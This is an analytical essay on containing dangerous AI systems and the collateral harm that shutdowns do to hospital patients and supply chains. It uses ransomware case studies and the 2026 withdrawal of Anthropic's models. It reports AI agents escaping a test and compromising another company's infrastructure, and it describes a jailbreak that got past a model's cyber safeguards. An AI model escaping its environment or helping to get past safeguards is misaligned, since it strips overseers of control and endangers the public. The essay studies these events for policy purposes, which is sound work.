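# Stopping a Dangerous AI System at the Cost of People Near It: When Is the Harm Justified?

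## What containment cuts off, and who stands inside the boundary

Containment means stopping a dangerous AI system from acting or spreading by limiting it, disconnecting it or shutting down what it runs on. Most of the planning for it dates from 2025 and 2026 and mostly concerns loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes that definition from the International AI Safety Report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, defines it much more loosely. Under the bill, a system need only pursue, outside of testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

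Containing a dangerous AI system can harm other people because AI systems usually share buildings, networks and power supplies with other software. A hospital may run its drug-dosage software in the same data centre as the suspect model, so cutting the power there would shut down the hospital's software too. Collateral harm is harm that containment does to people who are not responsible for the danger. A bystander is a person who bears that harm, such as a patient whose hospital loses a system it relies on. The containment boundary is the line around everything a measure cuts off or confines, whether or not it belongs to the dangerous system. Someone has to decide where to draw that boundary, and it will sometimes include systems that a hospital depends on.

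### Why an off switch may not be enough

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which specialised processors in a data centre load and run. The model itself only produces output, which a separate program turns into emails, purchases or commands to equipment. That program holds the passwords and account keys, and usually runs on another company's servers. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, counts at least six places where someone could halt a running system, but halting it at any one of them leaves something still operating.

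| Where the halt falls | Who typically controls it | What the halt misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued |
| The program's access to tools and services | The company using the system | The program may retry, or find another tool for the same job |
| The server that runs the program | That company, or its cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
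| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with commands already sent |
| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Existing export controls govern who acquires chips, not what the chips then do |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere persist, and the logs may be lost |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, grant that shutdown is practical and effective in many settings, where the model runs on known machines that the operator can disconnect. But they say people must notice the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Stopping a component also may not stop the process it belongs to, since other people and machines may already have acted on its output.

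Tracing an intrusion to its source can be hard. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an internal test onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

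Responders who do not know which machines to stop can shut down a larger group of them, which widens the containment boundary. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) regard shutdown as relatively straightforward if the system has stayed inside data centres. If it has spread across personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could shut it down. They suggest researching measures such as turning off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

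Gruetzemacher sorts the possible measures into three classes. Class 0 measures are limited to a single data centre. Class 1 measures extend to whole cloud regions, networks and fleets of robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably affect billions of people by disrupting their medical, food and water supplies. Gruetzemacher does not assume that anyone can identify the rogue system's machines, and thinks indiscriminate disruption may well be necessary. The size of the boundary and the number of bystanders inside it therefore depend on how much the responders know, as well as on how dangerous the system is.

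### Three ways the harm reaches people

Most plainly, containment cuts people off from the AI service itself. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. The people cut off included cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who had been using the more powerful model. The withdrawal reached people beyond the order's target because Anthropic could not tell users apart, not because they shared a building.

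Losing a service does more harm the longer people have relied on it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet have no workable way of doing the job without it. It needs a fallback, either a weaker but safer system or a manual procedure, that takes over when the main system stops. The House bill directs regulators to consider moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the same technology.

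An earlier version of the model does not help a hospital that never used the model and only rented servers in the same building. Its patients lose other services that ran inside the boundary. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart point out that unplugging an entire data centre harms outsiders if important non-AI computing shares it, and they advise against housing the two together. That is good advice for new data centres, but responders who must cut off a system today can only choose which lanes to spare. A lane is a channel of essential service, such as medicine ordering or freight dispatch, that runs through the systems the responders want to cut off. An exemption is a decision to keep a lane running while the rest is shut off.

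Legislators are already considering boundaries of this size. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) that would allow a minister to gain "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres and widely deployed AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks would include large-scale disruption to essential services, but shutting down a busy data centre could cause the same kind of disruption.

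Other people are far from the boundary and suffer later, through knock-on effects. Electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics keep hospitals and food distributors stocked. A pharmacy with working computers can still run out of insulin because a warehouse two hundred miles away cannot dispatch its lorries. Some of these effects make the original failure harder to fix, as when a communications failure hampers the crews sent to repair it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that disruption need not spread. Alternative suppliers, independent operators and emergency procedures can stop it, provided they do not depend on the system that failed.

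The harm from containment depends heavily on how long it lasts, and it tends to last a long time. In Gruetzemacher's account, responders have to neutralise the threat before they lift the measures, because lifting them early would bring back the original danger. A hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices, and the servers stay offline while responders search for them. Gruetzemacher also says that a digital infrastructure outage lasting days could severely disrupt supply chains or break them altogether. Hospitals and suppliers have been through long shutdowns from other causes, which give some measure of the harm.

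These kinds of harm are worth separating because they call for different precautions. Fallbacks protect people who depend on the AI, separate hosting protects people whose services would otherwise share its servers, and spare stock protects people further down the supply chain. The complaints also differ. A patient whose hospital chose to rely on the suspect model is in a somewhat different position from one whose hospital happened to share servers with it.

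### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as a unit. The operators of one region see signs that a model running there may be copying itself to machines elsewhere, but they cannot tell whether it is. The region also runs dosage checks for forty hospitals and the dispatch system of a medicine distributor. If the danger is real and nobody acts, 10,000 people will die.

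The operators can cut off the whole region, or they can cut it off with an exemption for the medical and logistics lanes.

| Option | Share of the danger it removes | Expected deaths among patients from the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 |
| Full cut-off | 95% | 6 |
| Cut-off with the medical and logistics lanes exempt | 80% | 1 |

"Expected" here means the statistical average over the ways the outage might go. The actual number of deaths could be zero or many more than six. The exemption protects less because an open lane is still a connection to the outside, and a model trying to leave might be able to use it.

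The two risks also differ in that the 10,000 die only if the danger is real, while the patients are at risk as soon as the operators act, even if the model was only running an unusual backup. The decision therefore depends heavily on how likely the danger is. The operators do not know that probability, so the calculation can wait until the report has something to say about it. For now, the operators can leave the region running, cut off everything, or keep the two lanes open and accept more of the danger. Real operators would have much worse information and less time to examine it.

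Four ideas from moral philosophy bear on the choice. Necessity requires that no less harmful measure would achieve enough of the same protection, which makes the full cut-off questionable once someone proposes the exemption. Proportionality requires that the harm done not be too great relative to the harm prevented. A constraint is a moral rule against harming people that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. A lesser-evil justification is the claim that harming an innocent person is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm to others.

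A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Six deaths might be proportionate to the danger but unnecessary if the exemption would have protected people well enough. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing patients may think proportionality is the wrong test.

Policy documents use some of the same words, but not always with the same meaning. Gruetzemacher would set the threshold for each class of containment roughly in proportion to the damage that class would itself cause, so harm to bystanders counts from the start. The House bill requires an emergency order to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which covers the danger but not the harm to the patients. The bill includes the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure among the things officials must consider when they write the standing rules, but the clause on emergency orders does not repeat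 it.

### Two simple answers

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that strong AI systems run across many computers and that there is no single plug to pull. Many people's first response to a dangerous system is that you always cut it off. The article quotes an optimistic version of this response from President Trump, who said that "we always have something to stop them".

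The answer has some merit. Hesitation is dangerous when a system may be copying itself, because a cut-off may achieve very little once a copy has left. But that is also a reason not to use the full cut-off every time. If a copy has already left, six patients still die, and the benefit is much smaller than the 95% figure suggests. If the alarm was false, they die for no benefit, and anyone who follows the rule will cause the same harm at every false alarm. The rule also has no natural stopping point. Applied all the way up Gruetzemacher's classes, it ends with turning off a country's power as a precaution.

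The opposite answer is that you never sacrifice patients. It also starts from something true, since the patients did not build the model, most of them have never heard of it, and they came to the hospital for care. But leaving the region running may also have victims. The 10,000 are as innocent as the six, and some of them are presumably in hospital too. A defender can reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them. This is a serious reply, but it depends on whether cutting off a hospital's computers counts as killing its patients, which is not obvious.

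Taken literally, though, the rule forbids even the careful cut-off with the exemption, because someone is expected to die in that case too. The only option left is to do nothing. The rule would also protect any system that runs beside a hospital's. A developer could make sure that nobody ever switched off its model just by renting the next rack to a clinic.

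## What past shutdowns did to patients and supplies

Real evidence on harms like the six deaths in the invented case comes mostly from cyberattacks, because organisations under attack often switch off or disconnect their own systems to stop malicious software from spreading. They are containing an attack by criminals instead of an AI system. The attack also does harm, and most researchers have had to measure both harms together. To isolate the harm from containment, they would need to know what would have happened to the same patients if the operators had left everything connected.

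### Ireland switches off its health service's computers

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, including 54 acute hospitals. At 1 a.m. on May 14, 2021, attackers who had been inside its network for eight weeks set off Conti, ransomware that encrypts files so that attackers can demand money for the key. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review for the HSE's board, the HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet to contain the attack and find out how far it had gone. This cut off the attackers' access.

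Staff immediately lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. That morning, 31 of the 54 hospitals announced they were cancelling at least some services. Emergency care continued and the ambulance service was unaffected. The attackers released a decryption key six days later without a ransom, but the HSE did not recover all its servers until September 21. PwC thinks recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key.

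HSE managers told PwC that the attackers had encrypted 80% of the HSE's systems, and hospitals would have lost the use of those even without the shutdown. But Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General points out in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that the shutdown also took down the systems that the ransomware had not touched.

The auditor also describes some hospitals where the effects of the ransomware and the containment can be separated fairly well. Ireland's voluntary hospitals are publicly funded but independently run, and many have their own IT. At several of them the local systems kept working, and the main problem was that the HSE had cut off the national systems they relied on. With the national imaging system offline, for instance, hospitals could still take X-rays but could not look up old ones or share new ones. Most of the harm to patients there therefore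 came from the containment. The separation is not perfect, because the ransomware might have reached some of those national systems within hours if the HSE had left them running.

The disruption was most visible in radiotherapy. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that treatment stopped at all five public centres, interrupting the care of 513 patients. The treatment machines need to download each patient's plan from an information system, which was off. Staff did not know who their current patients were. They used the national media to ask patients to phone in, asked them how many sessions they had had, and searched the confidential-waste bins for paperwork.

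The most urgent patients had cancers, such as head and neck cancers, for which prolonging treatment is known to worsen the outcome. In the Dublin network they waited one to three working days, while in Cork the median gap was six working days and the longest was 17. Once treatment resumed, the centres worked six days a week and often added a session to make up the lost dose. Private centres, whose systems were unaffected, took the emergencies.

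Chemotherapy continued with little disruption because Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing nationally. PwC noticed that, across the health service, the parts that still relied on paper coped best.

In The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*, the HSE's chief executive said there was no indication that any patient had died because of the attack. That is some evidence against a large, obvious death toll, but a small rise in deaths across 54 hospitals would be hard to notice without a statistical study, and a tumour that regrows after a gap in treatment may take years to kill. The auditor could not separate the appointments lost to the attack from those lost to Covid-19, and concluded that the long-term effect on patients was not yet known. The HSE itself spent €51 million on the attack in 2021, a figure that excludes the voluntary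 hospitals and much of the staff time.

Organisations that spotted the intruders earlier lost much less. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin and the Department of Health both saw suspicious activity before the ransomware ran, and blocked it. The department still shut down some services on May 14 while it checked its systems. Its email returned after six days, but it did not reconnect to a shared government platform until June 14, so even a successful defence with a limited shutdown left it partly disconnected for a month.

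### Fuel deliveries and pharmacy payments

On May 7, 2021, a week before the Irish attack, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware in its business network. The company's pipeline carries roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The ransomware had not reached the equipment that controls the pipeline, but the company stopped the pipeline in case it spread there. Before pumping resumed on May 12, thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

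The cause is clearer here than in any of the other cases, because the company, rather than the attackers, stopped the fuel as a precaution. That precaution may have been right, since malware in the control equipment could have stopped the pipeline for much longer. The case is less informative about patients. The familiar figures cover barrels, prices and empty filling stations, and nobody can work out from them how many treatments were missed.

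Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handles insurance claims and prescription payments for much of the US health system. After ransomware struck it on February 21, 2024, UnitedHealth disconnected Change's data centres to protect everyone else, and many hospitals cut their own links to Change. Pharmacies could not check what a patient's insurance would cover, so some patients had to pay full price or go without their medication. Most pharmacy services were back within about two weeks, but claims and payments took much longer. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment.

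In this case the attackers probably did most of the damage, because they had encrypted the systems that processed the payments. The disconnection must have added some damage by cutting off services that the ransomware had not reached, but the survey's questions to hospitals covered the whole incident, so its results don't show how much. Patients were harmed at pharmacy counters because of a company most of them had presumably never heard of, even though no hospital ward was inside the containment boundary.

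### Deaths in US hospitals hit by ransomware

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). The researchers linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

The researchers studied patients who were already in hospital on the day it discovered the attack. Hospitals under attack turn ambulances away, so comparing deaths before and after an attack would mean comparing different kinds of patients. People still in hospital on any given day are also sicker, on average, than people who have already gone home. The researchers therefore measured the gap in death rates between patients present on the day and patients discharged in the weeks before it, and did the same for the same dates at hospitals that were not attacked.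 They took the effect of the attack to be the first gap minus the second, a method called difference-in-differences. They also adjusted for age, diagnosis, intensive care and other factors that affect the risk of dying.

The results below come from the study's appendix, with 95% intervals worked out from its standard errors.

| Patients already in hospital when the attack began | Average death rate in the sample | Extra deaths per 100 patients | 95% interval |
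|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked hospitals, compared with similar hospitals in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Attacked hospitals, compared with hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Nearest neighbours of attacked hospitals | 4.04% | 0.03 | −0.9 to 0.9 |

That is a rise of 34 to 38% in the death rate, or about one extra death for every 70 to 80 of these patients. The effect is large, but the intervals are wide. When Neprash and colleagues left out two big attacks that each hit many hospitals at once, the estimates fell slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26, and the first was no longer significant at the 5% level.

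An earlier working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, put the main estimate at 0.77, so the number depends somewhat on how the analysis is done. The paper also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. That may just be noise, but it could also mean that some of the extra deaths were among people who would have died within weeks anyway. I would still be surprised if the true effect were zero, and the working paper gives some idea of the mechanism.

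Clinical staffing did not change during attacks, but staff lost access to their tools. Imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week and ambulance arrivals by 26%.

None of this evidence distinguishes servers that attackers encrypted from servers that hospitals switched off, and most attacks probably involved both. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a US hospital network where malware encrypted more than 1,300 servers in October 2020. The IT team shut down all network access to protect the main site, and the hospital lost its records, imaging, phones and email. Nobody could say which of those losses the malware would have caused on its own.

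Who made a hospital's computers unavailable is not very important for predicting the effects of an AI shutdown, because a doctor who cannot open a scan is in the same position either way. The mortality figure is a reasonable measure of what happens to older inpatients when a hospital suddenly loses its computers, but it is a poor guide to the harm caused by hospitals' decisions to disconnect, because disconnecting may also have saved lives by limiting the attack.

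Security measures may also harm patients long after the emergency. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* reports on research that found higher death rates among heart attack patients in the months and years after a data breach. The researchers attributed the increase to the way hospitals changed their security afterwards, rather than to the hackers.

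The harm may also reach people at other hospitals. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies, including one of cardiac arrests treated at hospitals near an attacked one. In that study, the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The table shows little or no change at neighbouring hospitals, but it covers patients who had already been admitted, whereas someone in cardiac arrest arrives by ambulance at an emergency department that has just taken in another hospital's patients.

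Straw and colleagues identify two groups of patients at particular risk. The first needs treatment within minutes or hours, for example after a stroke or major trauma. The second relies on digital services for continuing care, for example for diabetes or cancer, and can deteriorate quickly without them. More than half of the 316 harms in their database come from Reddit posts, which are useful for discovering kinds of harm but can't show how often they occur.

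### An outage with no attacker

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Any harm that followed came from the loss of the computers alone, because there was no attacker and nobody had decided to disconnect anything.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which data were available, or 34%. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses as part of a project to detect ransomware. They judged that 239 of the 1,098 services that went down were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing scans and health records. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% had outages of more than 48 hours.

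The study shows how widely a single fault can spread, but it did not measure what happened to patients, and external scans cannot detect whether staff had a workaround. Multiplying the 759 hospitals by the death rates from the ransomware study would be a mistake, because most of these outages lasted less than a shift.

Hospitals that fall back on emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. The difference from the CrowdStrike outage probably has a lot to do with whether people could trust the systems. CrowdStrike's customers knew what was wrong and could use each machine as soon as they had repaired it. In Ireland, each hospital where the attackers had been active could reconnect only after a security firm had checked its systems, and full internet access came last. A hospital cut off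 because an AI system may have copied itself would be much more like the Irish hospitals than like CrowdStrike's customers.

### What hospitals use AI for, and how they plan to stop it

The studies so far concern records, scans and phones. AI tools are a newer dependency, and in 2026 many of them still support treatment only indirectly. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) reports that the US hospital system UCHealth uses them for documentation, billing and scheduling, but that they cannot place orders and a human signs every order and note. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column* describes ChatEHR, a tool that lets Stanford clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Other tools are more directly involved in care. The American Hospital Association's *Hospitals Are Harnessing AI to Enhance Patient Safety* (2025) gives the example of software that helps remote nurses spot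 patients who are deteriorating.

Hospitals have begun to plan for switching AI tools off. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that Parkview Health and others now design the kill switch before a tool launches, and UCHealth's tools have one too. Practice seems uneven, as Duke-Margolis (2026) still saw an urgent need for health systems to plan how to manage AI's risks to patients.

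A switch of this kind stops one tool, but it doesn't help a hospital that falls within someone else's containment boundary. *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Parkview's fallback for that larger problem, an isolated, read-only copy of the patient record that staff can open on a phone when the main network is down. It would have helped the Irish radiotherapy centres a great deal. But the copy is stored in the cloud, so staff would lose access to it too if responders cut off the cloud region that hosts it.

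In June 2026, Israel's Health Ministry blocked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other outside AI tools on computers connected to government hospital networks because it was worried about cyberattacks. This was a milder cut-off which, like the withdrawal of Anthropic's models that same month, removed an AI service and left everything else running. *Israel blocks hospital AI tools* (Hadar, 2026) quotes a hospital doctor who uses chatbots on his own laptop instead, mostly for presentations and grant applications. Shahar Shelly, director of neurology at Rambam hospital, accepted that the block closes off one route for attackers. But he said that doctors would now upload patient information from their phones, where the hospital cannot see it, and that the effect on those who want to use the tools was "close to zero".

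These are the views of a couple of doctors, and nobody has published figures on use before and after. If they are right, the block did patients very little harm because the models were still running and doctors could reach them another way. A shutdown of the models themselves would leave no such route. The episode is therefore better evidence of how easily people get around a partial block than of how much harm a complete one would do.

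### Estimating the harm of a wider shutdown

Straw and colleagues cite an estimate by Neprash's team that ransomware attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients across the 148 hospitals in the study, or about one for every two hospitals. At that rate, roughly 20 Medicare patients would die in a moderate-sized shutdown like the invented case, if its forty hospitals lost their computers as completely as hospitals do in a ransomware attack. Statistical uncertainty alone widens the range to about 6 to 33 deaths.

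In the invented case, the hospitals lose only their dosage checks and a supplier's deliveries, so six deaths is not an unreasonable estimate. The estimate of 20 covers only older patients who were already in hospital, so it leaves out younger patients, people in diverted ambulances, and people whose cancer treatment started late.

The harm from a shutdown probably grows faster than the number of hospitals it affects. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed nearly all the emergency patients whom an attacked hospital could not take, and Ireland's private centres did the same for urgent radiotherapy patients. If a containment measure takes down every hospital in a region, no nearby hospital can take those patients. Multiplying the deaths at one hospital by the number of hospitals would therefore underestimate the total, though none of these studies shows by how much.

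A planned shutdown could do less harm than these outages if hospitals were warned. The hospitals in these studies lost their systems without notice, often in the middle of the night. Operators who plan to cut off a cloud region might be able to give hospitals an hour to print drug charts and treatment lists. With those printouts, the Irish staff would not have had to search through waste bins. Any estimate of how many lives an hour would save is a guess, and a fast-moving AI system might not leave time for a warning.

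Past shutdowns provide hardly any data for estimating the harm from interrupted supplies. Colonial's pipeline restarted after five days, and the Change Healthcare survey counted hospitals that reported a problem, not patients harmed. If a medicine distributor stopped dispatching for three weeks, some people would presumably die, but no study here gives a rate. A shutdown of a country's power or internet would resemble these cases even less, and any estimate of its harm has to rely on forecasts.

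There is also no measurement yet of what happens to patients when a hospital loses AI software that has monitored its wards for years. Irish hospitals could go back to paper, but their staff still knew how to work that way.

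## Whether a narrower measure would do

Patients can die when a hospital suddenly loses its computers, so anyone planning to contain an AI system should first look for a way that keeps the hospital running. The necessity condition requires this search, because a measure fails the condition if a less harmful one would protect people well enough.

### Comparing the options

Applying the condition takes four steps.

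1. List the measures that responders could carry out in the time they have, including combinations of measures and doing nothing.
2. Estimate how much of the danger each one removes and how much collateral harm it does.
3. Strike out any measure that does more harm than another on the list without protecting people any better.
4. Put the rest in order from least to most harmful. Each now protects people better than the one before it. Move up the list only while the extra protection is enough to justify the extra harm.

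The third step is usually easy. Suppose someone at the invented cloud region suggests cutting the building's electricity instead of its network connections. If that would not contain the model any more securely, and the hospitals would take longer to recover, the operators can reject the idea without any moral argument.

People disagree about the fourth step. In the invented case, the operators must decide whether the full cut-off's 15 extra points of protection, compared with the exemption, justify five extra deaths. Both measures provide the other 80 points, so those points don't support choosing the full cut-off. Defenders of a drastic measure often compare it with doing nothing, which makes almost anything look necessary in an emergency.

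Whether 15 points is enough is a moral judgment, and better engineering estimates won't settle it. If the operators try to avoid the judgment by considering only alternatives that protect people equally well, they will have to ignore a measure that saves a thousand patients and gives up a hundredth of a point of protection, and the full cut-off will nearly always pass. If they instead always choose the least harmful measure that does some good, they will often leave most of the danger in place. Anything in between requires deciding how much protection justifies a given amount of harm, and two operators who agree on every estimate can still disagree about that. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save will demand more protection for each patient's life than someone who counts all deaths equally.

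It also matters who bears the harm. A narrower measure might spare patients but cost the developer a month of revenue or keep its engineers up for three nights. Those burdens are real, but they should count for much less than harm to the patients, because the developer, not the patients, built the dangerous system. An operator who rejects the narrower measure as "impractical" may have given the developer's money too much weight.

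If a system may be copying itself, the protection lost during an hour's search for a narrower measure could outweigh that measure's benefit. It may then be right to cut off everything and restore each part once someone has checked it. This justifies the full cut-off only while the checking continues. Responders have to repeat the steps as they learn more, because a measure that was necessary at first may not stay necessary.

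The options also depend on what people did years earlier. If nobody built a fallback, the full cut-off may be the only adequate measure left, and the operators would be right to use it. But necessity is a poor excuse for a company that considered building a fallback and decided against it to save money.

### From blocking one use to cutting off everything

The narrowest measures block a particular use of a system and leave the rest alone. For example, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters, but only in runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A restriction like this works if the responders have correctly identified what makes the system dangerous. Otherwise, they may lose time blocking the wrong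 thing.

Responders can also restrict who uses a system. In mid-2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Vetting helps when the danger is that criminals or foreign spies will misuse the model, but much less when the danger is the model's own behaviour, because the model behaves the same way whoever is using it.

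A fallback lets responders stop the suspect system completely. Customers reach most large models through the developer's servers, so the developer can often send their requests to an older model without customers having to do anything. Anthropic already does this for individual requests. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

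Switching a hospital's dosage software to an older model is riskier than switching a chatbot. The older model may misread instructions written for the newer one, so the hospital needs to test the switch in advance, much as it tests its emergency generator. The older model may also share the fault that made the newer one dangerous, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways. It also has to run outside the containment boundary, or it will stop working along with everything else inside, as Parkview's cloud copy of its records could.

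If a good fallback exists, responders should usually prefer it to an exemption. Both reduce the harm, but an exemption does so by leaving something connected, while a fallback gives up little or no protection. Responders can grant an exemption on the spot, but someone must have built the fallback beforehand.

The full cut-off is a last resort, but it may be the only adequate measure when nobody can tell which machines the system has reached, as in the wider classes of containment that Gruetzemacher describes. Even then, responders can reduce the harm by keeping the cut-off short and warning hospitals first.

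### Keeping a medical lane open

Any part of the network left open may give the dangerous system somewhere to run, and the parts most worth keeping open can be the hardest to keep open safely. A medicine-ordering system, for example, is useful because it connects hospitals, wholesalers, warehouses and delivery firms, so anything that got into it could reach many other computers.

How much the lost protection matters depends on the danger. If criminals are misusing a model, a measure that is 80% effective might prevent four attacks out of five. If one copy of a model is enough to cause the catastrophe, containment that is 80% effective has a one-in-five chance of failing completely. Even a small leak would be a complete failure in that case, so responders should be much stricter about what they leave open.

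An exemption is more likely to be safe enough when the exempted service can run without the suspect system. If the suspect model checks a hospital's medicine doses, an exemption would leave a possibly hostile system doing that work, so the hospital needs a fallback instead. The responders should also know which machines the service uses, and be able to separate them from the rest or move the service to clean ones. It helps if the service exchanges only a few simple kinds of message, such as an order for 200 boxes of insulin, because a pharmacist can check such an order and nobody could check everything sent over an unrestricted internet connection.

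People also have to watch the lane while it is open, and somebody on duty must have the authority to close it immediately. The exemption should expire after a short time unless the responders renew it, because a lane opened in a hurry may otherwise stay open out of habit. Finally, a lane should be exempted only if losing it could soon cause serious harm. Insulin orders would qualify and hospital billing mostly would not, although pharmacy payments might, as the Change Healthcare attack showed.

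Ireland's national imaging system in 2021 would have been a hard case for an exemption. Doctors badly needed it, but it could not have met the condition about knowing the machines until someone had inspected them. Exempting it before that inspection would have been a gamble, though doing so afterward would have been much easier to defend.

Exemptions also add up, and ten lanes that are each fairly safe may together leave a large gap. Every hospital, power company and bank will think its lane is essential, and most will have a decent argument. This is a good reason to settle the list before an emergency and to admit only lanes that already meet the conditions. A hospital that wants a place on the list would then have a reason to separate its critical systems from everything else.

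### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best real test of necessity so far came in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

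*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the government became involved. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about Fable 5 but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

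The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on both models. Under US rules, letting a foreign national use controlled technology can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. The order therefore barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so the company withdrew both models from everyone and left its other models available.

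The government gave little public explanation. Its letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Still, officials' alarm was understandable. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class had superhuman hacking skills and were too dangerous for general release, so the safeguards were the main reason to think Fable 5 was safe to sell. Someone had got past them within days. Bessent was already worried about attacks on the financial system, and Nolan reports growing unease in the security agencies as Anthropic gave Mythos to more companies.

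Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said no company could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in statute that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

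More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google complained in a letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that defenders had only a short time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers made full use of such models, and that the restriction shortened it. Some of these companies had lost a product they wanted, so they weren't neutral. But their argument was also about public safety, because attackers can still exploit a weakness that defenders don't find.

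On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to GovConWire. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an X post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

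The table roughly compares the measures, assuming the danger was a jailbreak of Fable 5, which is what Anthropic understood the government to mean.

| Measure | Protection against the jailbreak | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter on Fable 5, with an older model taking blocked requests | Most of it, once the filter is ready | People whose harmless requests look suspicious |
| Withdraw Fable 5, keep Mythos 5 | All of it | The public |
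| Bar foreign nationals from both models | Only against foreign users | Foreign nationals, including staff of US companies |
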